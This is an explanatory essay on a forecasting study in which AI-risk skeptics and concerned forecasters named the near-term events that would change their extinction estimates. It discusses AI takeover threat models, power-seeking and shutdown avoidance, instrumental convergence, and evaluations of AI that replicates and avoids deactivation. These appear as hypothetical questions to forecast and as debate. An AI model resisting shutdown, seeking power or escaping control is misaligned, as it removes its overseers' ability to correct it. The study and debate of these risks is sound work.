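Before rounding, the logarithmic measure falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and say the gap should shrink to 21.48 points. Averaging the percentage points directly gives a gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of just over 4.5%.

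A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They can expect to converge only because a no is more likely and would bring Yael's level of worry closer to Blake's.

Even this reported narrowing depends on the compromise probability, so it is what an observer halfway between Yael and Blake would expect. Yael can't consistently expect her own estimate to fall, and with her 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9.

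A near-term crux could in principle explain nearly all of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people, one who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so either outcome would leave them in close agreement, and the VOD is 99% of its maximum. Blake and Yael would still be at least 19 points apart after either outcome, so different expectations about this event can't be the main reason they disagree.

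### What would change each group's mind

The table shows how much the median member of each group would learn from the answers to some of the questions, as a share of the maximum VOI. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers have halved their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
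| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
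| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 0% | 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

The most informative near-term question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign of what else had happened. If people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. A change of mind in 2030 is weaker evidence when it comes from someone you think reasons badly today. Gus, a skeptic, said that alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views wasn't necessarily a reason for Gus to change too.

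The concerned group had somewhat more trust in superforecasters than the skeptics had in alignment researchers. But the two questions aren't equivalent, because superforecasters would have to raise their median about thirteenfold, while the researchers would have to halve their estimates. Peer opinion is also an unsatisfying crux because it leaves open what evidence would persuade the peers.

Each group's other leading cruxes reflected its doubts. Many skeptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that AI probably wouldn't seek power by default. Their top five cruxes by VOI included whether deadlier technology would emerge, whether an AI would swing an election without anyone directing it to, and whether developers would shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. Apart from war, the concerned group's top questions were about alignment and dangerous abilities.

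These lists don't overlap, as Rosenberg and colleagues report, but that holds only when the questions are ranked by VOI itself. When they are ranked by share of the maximum, the autonomy question comes second for the skeptics, and it is near the top for the concerned group on either ranking. The sample is also too small for precise rankings. To see what other groups of eleven might have said, FRI repeatedly drew new groups at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. For the skeptics, the superforecaster question ranked above any given other question in about three quarters of these samples, but much of the rest of their ranking looked like noise.

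Individuals could expect to learn more than the group medians suggest. When each person's best question is used, the median share of the maximum rises to 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, a question worth about 5% of the maximum could be one with a 20% chance of a yes, where a yes would lower their estimate to about 6% and a no would raise it to about 30%. These medians are probably somewhat too high, because the forecasts were hasty, and picking the best of many favors questions whose importance was overestimated by mistake.

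### Growth, testing and other weak cruxes

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. Besides growth and testing, they covered:

- AI writing published review articles and popular apps by itself
- a partisan divide over the importance of AI
- published examples of AI models pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation
- agreement among scientists in other fields that intelligent agents would tend to pursue such goals

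Many participants saw little connection between 4% growth in the United States and the risk of extinction. Some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The zero for published examples of instrumental goals is more surprising, since both groups considered such behavior important. The question may have been too easy to satisfy. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

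Of the 37 questions, the one about testing produced the widest gap between the groups' median probabilities. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing by 2030, and the skeptics gave 10%. But the median person in each group would have kept their estimate of the risk the same whether or not that happened.

A testing rule may have mattered little because of how participants interpreted their task. They could consider what the rule itself would do or what they could infer from its existence about the world in 2030, and most seem to have done the latter. A rule could make AI safer and also be a sign that something had frightened the government, and these two effects could cancel out.

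Participants also disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a reason to worry more. If world output grew by more than 15% in a year by 2070, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. This was still the most informative event for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum. The concerned group's median forecast of its probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every forecast in the concerned group was higher than every skeptic's.

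Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, would respond to explosive economic growth from AI in opposite ways. Vincent's estimate of the risk would rise to 60% with such growth and fall to 13.9% without it, because AI able to transform the economy would probably also be able to do great harm. Stella's would fall to 1% with such growth and be 19.8% without it. The question excluded output from AI that humans didn't control, so Stella took a yes to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Arguments about whether AI will cause explosive growth may therefore settle much less about the danger than the people making them think.

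Some events would change estimates greatly but have a low value of information because hardly anyone expects them. Two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the skeptics gave them only a 0.25% chance. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 2%, but that group gave it a 5% chance.

### What would bring the groups together or drive them apart

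Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, one of the two versions of the autonomy question would remove more disagreement than any other crux. The next best question, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, came first for only seven pairs.

The autonomy question would also be much more informative for the skeptics if the concerned group were right about the chance of a yes. The median skeptic put that chance at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities, the median rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth place to second. A skeptic may therefore expect to learn almost nothing from these evaluations while a concerned participant expects the skeptic to learn a lot.

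The question whose answer would increase disagreement the most was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. Learning the answer would increase the disagreement between the median pair, Riley (who put the risk at 30%) and Claire (one in a billion), by 10.33% on FRI's logarithmic measure.

Good news from researchers whom only Riley trusts would bring Riley and Claire closer together, because Riley's estimate would fall to 15% and Claire's would stay the same. But both think this news is unlikely. Riley gave it a 20% chance and Claire 1%. If the researchers simply keep their views, Riley's estimate would rise to 33.8%, so the two should expect to move further apart.

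### How far to trust these forecasts

Some participants gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 0.1% can't also give a crux a 20% chance and put the risk at 1% if it happens, because those two numbers alone imply an overall risk of at least 0.2%. FRI asked people to revise such answers. It dropped six sets of forecasts that remained inconsistent and seven more that implied an implausible risk of 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen. These 13 sets were 2% of the 647 total, and four of them were for the question about superforecasters changing their minds.

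Passing this test doesn't make a forecast reliable. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the escalating disasters, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%. The event made the median participant more worried in the shorter exercise but less worried in the longer one, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

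Rosenberg and colleagues give two different figures for the skeptics' median estimate if the autonomy question resolves yes. Their main results give 1%, a tenfold increase from 0.1%, but a more detailed discussion of the same question gives 0.25%, which is only two and a half times as high as 0.1%.

People may also react to real events differently than they expect. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because governments were taking AI more seriously.

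Two forecasters who read the same description of an event may picture different things. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, gave the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless episode that only technically counts. They would appear to disagree about what the event meant, but might react the same way if they saw it happen.

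The study's largest gap is that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) considered the questions one at a time. In its summary of directions for further research, FRI notes that the events are probably correlated, so a world where evaluators find power-seeking AI is also more likely to be one where AI writes better AI. Nobody can add up the separate effects without knowing how they overlap. The results are good evidence that no single question on the list would settle much for most pairs, but weaker evidence that people who knew everything about the world in 2030 would still disagree as much.

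### Where the questions stood in December 2026

Most of the questions have a 2030 deadline, so some could already have resolved yes, but few could have resolved no. The table gives each group's median probability that an event would happen by its deadline.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Met on a plain reading |
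| AI reliably writes long, bug-free programs | 65% | 70% | Unclear |
| US regulation requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | Unclear |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | Unclear |
| AI causes a very large disaster within three days | 17% | 3% | Unmet for deaths, unclear for damage |

For mathematics, an AI system had to be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

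Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs the next day to confirm that all the steps were valid. People still can't practically read the proof, but the crux question required only a solution. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

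An AI system counted as "responsible for" a solution if a panel from Open Philanthropy judged that people had found the key pieces by prompting it. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A strict panel might ask where the other key ideas came from. The Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, is also a candidate. OpenAI released a solution in September, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November.

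Both groups had thought a yes unlikely. The skeptics' median forecast of 20% gives a Brier score of 1.28, better than the 1.62 for the concerned group's 10%, but both are far worse than the 0.5 they would have got by answering 50%. One question is little evidence of who forecasts better. The question also should have done little to change their minds about the risk, since its VOI was zero for the median skeptic and 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant.

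The coding question required AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long, and the proof-checkers found no invalid step in it. That is strong evidence that AI can help produce correct code at that scale. It doesn't establish reliability, which would take repeated successes, and most ordinary software has no equivalent of a proof-checker to confirm that it is free of bugs. Whether AI has met the standard matters little for the dispute, because both groups expected a yes and the answer had no informational value for the median skeptic.

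The answer to the testing question would be yes only if the US government implemented "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Tests that companies run voluntarily don't count. The wording doesn't specify whether a rule would have to cover all AI systems or only some, or whether official pressure on a company could count as regulation, so two people could look at the same policies and give different answers.

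For the autonomy question, evaluators such as METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023, must conclude that leading models have all three abilities after testing them in the real world or a close simulation of it. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found the condition about deactivation ambiguous. It might require only that other copies keep running when someone shuts one down, or something much harder.

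Participants saw other problems with this crux. Blake thought it partly measured whether evaluators could push a model into such behavior in a test, and gave much lower odds to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organizations had an incentive to announce that a model had technically passed. Ume, in the concerned group, gave a yes only a 6% chance, because Ume thought it would be reckless to test a powerful misaligned model in an open enough setting. Ume expected a yes mainly if the model was already safe, so a yes would have lowered Ume's risk estimate from 60% to 3%. This was the best convergent crux in the study, yet the two sides, and even members of the same side, could interpret a yes in opposite ways.

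The disaster question required AI to cause more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion in damage, within three days. In mid-2026, FRI's expert panel was still forecasting whether AI would cause an event that killed even 50 people, so the death threshold was far from met. Damage is harder to judge because people can disagree about how much an incident cost and how much of that AI caused. For its in-depth question about two escalating disasters, FRI specified that a fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, and that more than 80% of a panel must agree that the disaster wouldn't have reached the threshold without AI developments after 2022.

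The skeptics' own best crux also remains open, because it requires a new survey of the XPT's superforecasters in 2030.

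## Where the two sides come closer: longer horizons and wider harms

None of the near-term questions would have resolved much of the two groups' disagreement, so it may be about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups what AI might do by 2100, 2200 and 3023. The groups gave similar probabilities that AI will eventually do enormous harm, but they expected it at different times and in different forms.

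They also agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive by 2100. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a panel of American economists to judge whether it had arrived. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by then, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

### Severe harm over a thousand years

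The survey listed six severe outcomes. Three were forms of human extinction: people using AI to cause it, AI causing it intentionally, or AI causing it by accident. In the fourth, AI reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level. In the other two, most people survive, but the average life rating in the median country is below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. One of these results from people using AI to do great harm, for instance by building a worldwide surveillance state, and the other from AI making life worse without anyone directing it to.

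| At least one severe outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%, because the medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each put the total risk at 20%, split evenly between two of the periods, with each person leaving out a different period. The median for every period is then 10%, so the three medians add up to 30%, which is more than anyone's total.

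Going by the medians for the separate periods, the concerned group placed about nine tenths of its total risk before 2100, while the skeptics placed about a fifth of theirs there. This is the best evidence that the dispute is about timing. But for the later periods, the survey asked only about all six outcomes together. It asked about each outcome separately for the years before 2100, and there the groups had very different outcomes in mind.

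| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI more than halves the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Life rated below 4, because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Life rated below 4, without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
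| Powerful AI in use, life rated 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, life rated above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The skeptics thought a miserable but populated world more likely than the concerned group did. Extinction accounts for less than 1% of the sum of the skeptics' first six estimates and about two thirds of the concerned group's sum. If those shares held for the whole thousand years, extinction would account for about 0.2 percentage points of the skeptics' 30% and about 26 percentage points of the concerned group's 40%.

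The skeptics would probably put the chance of extinction higher over a longer period. One of them, James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Still, the groups in the survey agree about the long-run chance of severe harm, which is much weaker than agreeing about extinction.

The concerned group was also more hopeful. It gave a 38% chance to a world where people in the median country rate their lives above 8, nearly three times the skeptics' figure. The skeptics thought the most likely outcome was a world with powerful AI where people are about as satisfied as they are now. The two sides therefore disagree about how much AI will change life, for better or worse.

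### More than a question of survivors

The skeptics often argued that killing everyone would be very hard, so the two groups might have disagreed mainly about whether a few people in remote places would survive. FRI tested this by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%.

The concerned group's final median forecast for existential catastrophe was about 167 times the skeptics'. For the death of 60% of humanity, it was 32 times the skeptics', so the ratio between the groups is smaller at the lower threshold. But the gap in percentage points is larger, at 31 instead of 20.

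The same calculation as for the XPT puts the chance that mass death would lead to existential catastrophe at roughly 12% for the skeptics and 63% for the concerned group, a ratio of about five. The two groups disagreed even more about whether AI would kill most people in the first place. The XPT's forecasts for catastrophe and extinction showed the same pattern.

Neither question covers a future in which people survive but don't control it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the study's definition of existential catastrophe captured only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. For example, AI systems might seize power and run a booming economy while leaving many people alive. The institute replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but struggled to find workable criteria. The survey's severe outcomes could also miss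 such a future if the people in it were comfortable.

### Between powerful AI and AI in charge

The survey question closest to takeover asked for the year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never", which FRI takes to mean they thought there was less than a 50% chance of it ever happening.

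The same commenter objected that the question could include harmless futures, such as one where people choose to follow AI advisers that serve their interests, or gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. FRI agreed that the wording was "highly imperfect", and some participants didn't regard displacement as bad. The 405-year gap is therefore better evidence of how quickly each side expected AI to gain power than of how much danger each side saw.

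The skeptics' two answers look odd together. They were 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100, but expected people to stay in charge for another three and a half centuries. FRI went through their written explanations and held three follow-up calls to find out why, and Rosenberg and colleagues report several reasons:

- The last few percent of tasks may take very long to automate and may be the important ones. Self-driving cars handled most situations years before they could handle the rest.
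- Physical skill may lag behind thinking. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox: machines have found it easier to match people at reasoning than at moving and perceiving. An AI would need physical abilities to gain power over physical resources.
- AI may run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory experience as people do.
- People may not use powerful AI widely, because it costs too much or because they decide against it.

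Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, with effects comparable to the internet's. Others expected it to act independently but under the control of people or other AI systems, or expected people and AI to merge gradually. Skeptics also took seriously the possibility that AI would contribute to a war, an economic disaster or mass death that brought civilization down. In that scenario, humanity would recover and then either control AI or not build it again. A forecaster can therefore expect a terrible disaster this century and still give a very low probability of existential catastrophe.

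### Whether explosive growth would be a warning

The two groups also gave very different forecasts of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, which fits the idea that they disagreed about the pace of change. The question measured growth from the previous peak in output, so a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't count.

The split over whether such growth would be a bad sign ran through both groups:

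| If the growth happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| More worried | 5 | 5 |
| Less worried | 6 | 2 |
| No change | 0 | 4 |

Xander, a concerned participant, reasoned that a year of such growth would mean that AI at least as capable as people, and almost certainly far more capable, already existed and had not killed everyone, so Xander would lower the risk estimate to perhaps 25%. Hank, a skeptic, thought society might be more vulnerable to disruption by AI if the whole world shared the technology behind the growth. Flint, another skeptic, saw no connection between growth and extinction risk, reasoning that extinction would come from badly misaligned AI and that growth is weak evidence about alignment.

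Participants who thought explosive growth more likely also tended to give higher estimates of the risk, with a correlation of 0.72. This can be true even though the six concerned participants would find the growth reassuring, because someone can expect AI to become extremely powerful, fear the period when it does, and feel relieved if people come through that period still in control of the economy.

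Even if the two groups had agreed that the growth was coming, they would have remained far apart on the risk. The concerned group's median estimate was 26% if the growth happens, and the skeptics' was 0.5%. If it doesn't, the medians were about 20% and 0.1%. The skeptics' estimate is five times as high with growth, but still about a fiftieth of the concerned group's.

### If powerful AI arrives decades early

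Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a great deal since 2022. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the XPT's superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, the forecasting team that was more worried about an AI takeover, gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AGI slightly sooner than the panel's experts did. The institute also reports that these superforecasters' most common forecast of AI's importance had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

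Suppose a skeptic expected powerful AI in 2080, now expects it in 2040, and thinks it brings the same small risk of existential catastrophe every year once it exists. The number of years with this risk before the end of the century triples from 20 to 60, so an estimate of 0.12% should rise to about 0.36%. An earlier date alone could hardly raise that estimate to 20%. Even if powerful AI had arrived in 2023, an increase that large would require the skeptic to have originally expected it less than six months before the end of the century.

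The same reasoning applies to the wider set of harms. If everything the skeptics expected happened fifty years sooner, about half of the 12% they assign to the next century would move into this one, raising their estimate for the years before 2100 from 7.6% to 13.6%. If everything happened a full century sooner, the estimate would be 19.6%, still well below the concerned group's 35%.

These calculations could greatly understate the effect, because the yearly risk may not be constant. If AI becomes much more dangerous once it surpasses people at everything, the risk depends mostly on how soon that happens after powerful AI arrives. The skeptics thought it would take centuries. Someone who predicted powerful AI decades too late, because they thought it needed new conceptual breakthroughs, has reason to doubt their forecast of when AI will surpass people too. But if they expected the long wait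 because of slow robotics or cautious governments, the early arrival of powerful AI gives them less reason to revise that forecast.

The skeptics' forecasts suggest that rapid progress alone would not have alarmed them. Their median estimate of the risk started at about 0.1%. It would have risen to 0.2% if by 2030 an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, to 0.21% if an AI wrote and deployed better AI software without being asked, and to 0.3% if the computing power needed for a leading result fell a hundredfold within a month. All three figures are flash forecasts, but they are far below the 1.3% for two escalating disasters, which suggests that the skeptics would respond more to evidence of harm than of speed.

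FRI's survey after the XPT is a more direct test and supports the same conclusion. Even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was six times the superforecasters', so timing explains only part of the gap.

Early powerful AI would undercut the skeptics' claims that AI needs fundamental breakthroughs and that 2100 is too soon for dangerous systems. It would also weaken their confidence that people would respond in time, since governments would have fewer years to prepare. Their doubts that AI would want to kill everyone, or could reach people scattered across remote places, don't depend on when it arrives. James, for example, expected a long wait for human-level AI, then time for it to become misaligned, then a long time for it to try to kill everyone. An early arrival would shorten only the first stage, though it would leave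 more of the century for the other two.

A better test would have been to ask both groups to estimate the risk if AI surpassed people at everything, including physical work, by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute replied to the commenter that a question about something like superintelligence was among those it most wished it had included.

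## The reasons each side wrote down

The median skeptic in the 2023 study expected powerful AI this century but put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, so the skeptics must have had reasons other than timing to think humanity would survive it. Participants explained their reasons in writing, and each XPT team summarized its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues sort most of the written disagreement into four areas: when powerful AI will arrive, whether it would acquire goals that lead to killing everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The two groups also disagreed about how much weight to give untested arguments.

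FRI gave the skeptics aliases beginning with A to K and the concerned participants aliases beginning with P to Z.

### Whether AI would have a reason to kill everyone

Skeptics argued that an AI could have countless goals and that few of them would require human extinction. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would consider even that high. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

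The concerned group replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. They argued that instrumental convergence would be enough, because people use resources that an AI could want and might interfere with its plans. One XPT team had asked why an AI would fight over Earth when space contains far more resources. In the later study, Xander answered that an AI would have the fewest resources at the start, before it had expanded beyond Earth.

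Eve, a skeptic, made a more technical objection, taken from an essay by Andrei Plakhov of the Russian technology company Yandex. In one thought experiment, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it kills everyone to get more metal. Plakhov argues that no competent engineer would set such a goal. Engineers use regularization, which builds limits into what a system is trained to achieve. The reward would level off after a certain number of clips, and using time and materials would reduce it. Such a system might evade taxes or steal, but it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

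Wesley, in the concerned group, answered that limits don't remove the incentive to seek power. An AI that wants only a billion paper clips is still more likely to get them if nobody can turn it off. Wesley cited a mathematical result that covers many kinds of agents with limited goals. Eve replied that wanting to avoid shutdown is very different from wanting to kill everyone.

Eve's objection works against the original paper-clip story, though Wesley said that few researchers who worry about AI rely on it. Wesley's result shows that an incentive can exist, but not that it would outweigh the drawbacks of acting on it. Other skeptics stressed those drawbacks, arguing that violence is risky and that deception takes effort that could go into the task itself. By the end of the exchange, Eve and Wesley had narrowed their disagreement to whether ordinary misbehavior becomes catastrophic once a system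 is powerful enough, which they had no experiment to settle.

One skeptic fully expected a vastly superhuman AI to take power, but thought it would have absorbed human values from human data. Stella, in the concerned group, doubted that it would absorb those values. People can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal, and an AI could likewise imitate people in familiar situations but behave very differently in new ones.

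### Whether it could reach everyone

The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes alone have about ten thousand members. Another team thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than raccoons.

An AI could kill people in remote places without deliberately pursuing them. One XPT team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. That would affect people everywhere, even if the AI didn't regard anyone as a threat.

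Kim, a skeptic, saw a tension in the argument that an AI might deliberately exterminate humanity, because an AI powerful enough to succeed would have little need to, while a weaker one might need to but would probably fail. Pascal, in the concerned group, expected an AI that could already kill 60% of humanity to be clever enough to wait until it was sure it could kill everyone.

Pascal also asked Flint, a skeptic, whether Flint's estimate would change if an AI could cause extinction with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would, and Claire, another skeptic, thought people might wipe out ants if doing so took that small a share of their resources. Pascal then suggested that the answer depends on how much power AI comes to control. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times as large, and Pascal thought extinction would probably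 still take more than 0.1% of AI's resources. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought extinction could well take less than 0.1%. The discussion had moved from remote villages to economic growth, on which the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap at all.

### Whether people would stop it

James, a skeptic, argued that early harm from AI wouldn't necessarily make later catastrophe more likely, because society would respond to it like an immune system. Riley, in the concerned group, replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments had come close to nuclear war several times and handled climate change badly. Riley also thought competition would push companies to take risks. A company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth. If ten companies each accepted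 an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%.

The XPT's teams had a similar disagreement about whether anyone would give AI control over nuclear weapons. Some forecasters saw no reason to do so, since faster decisions would add danger without any benefit. Others expected armed forces to want faster decisions.

James noticed that his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' high forecasts worried them enough to work on the problem. He called this a "warning paradox". If everyone adopted his forecast and relaxed, one of his reasons for it would disappear.

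### How much an untested argument should count

Blake complained that a paper the concerned group had shared admitted a basic weakness in its own field: researchers could not check theories of AI risk by observation or with mathematics they trusted to describe the problem. Blake expected any such theory to fail in reality, and mentioned the fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Stella, summarizing the skeptics' case, agreed that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" have often been wrong.

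Wesley thought the case was short: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

Researchers can test whether AI systems seek power or deceive people, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that they do. Nobody can provide the same kind of evidence for extinction. Skeptics who wait for it will never be persuaded in time, but a forecaster who accepts every plausible story about an unprecedented event will believe far too many.

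### Two ways to multiply

Teshi, a member of the concerned group, thought the two sides calculated the risk in opposite ways. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning. The concerned group lists what must go right for humanity to survive and multiplies those chances, which Teshi called "default-failure" reasoning.

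Suppose extinction requires five steps, each with a 30% chance. The result is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%

Now suppose survival requires three safeguards, each with an 80% chance of working:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 49%

The second estimate of extinction is 200 times the first, although none of the individual probabilities looks extreme. A consistent forecaster would get the same answer both ways, so anyone who finds both sets of numbers plausible is wrong about at least one of them.

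One possible mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be very hard to control. If it does, each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has about a 4% chance. Every step still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises from 0.24% to about 18%. The safeguards may be related too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments take the danger seriously, and that each safeguard works 95% of the time if they do but only 20% of the time if they don't. The chance of failure then falls from 49% to 31%. Ignoring such connections therefore makes skeptics too optimistic and the concerned group too pessimistic. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, but this is hard to do consistently.

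Forecasters can also leave out other ways for humanity to die out. If the five steps describe only one, a second with a 1% chance would make the total about five times as high. In the other calculation, survival may not require all three safeguards. If any one is enough, and they work independently, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reason from routes to survival of this second kind. They describe four, any one of which would save humanity:

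- Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 66%, and at 50% each it is 6%. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes the approach because people debating AI usually assume that humanity survives and then ask what could go wrong.

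The method's estimate is too high if it leaves out any route to survival. For example, many rival AI systems might keep each other in check. If this fifth route had an even chance of working, it would halve the estimate. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also consider failures over thousands of years, so their method doesn't give an estimate for 2100 unless someone adds a deadline.

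The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. If a forecaster splits a 30% step into two equal ones, each should get about 55%, but people who give every step a moderate-sounding number may not make that correction. They can then underestimate the risk, as when ten steps at 30% each give 0.0006%. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The same habit can lead people to overestimate the risk, as when six safeguards at 80% each give a 74% chance that at least one fails.

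Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, faced this criticism after dividing the case for AI risk into six premises. In a reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that the problem was real but pointed out that forecasters who don't divide a claim may overlook how many things it requires. Carlsmith added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises and in terms of what must go right.

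### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and put a probability on each premise. They worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the results with the report's own estimates. Twelve other reviewers had answered a very similar survey, and the last column gives the median of their usable estimates for each premise.

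| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% | 70% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive | 40% | 58% | 58% |
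| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 2.8% |

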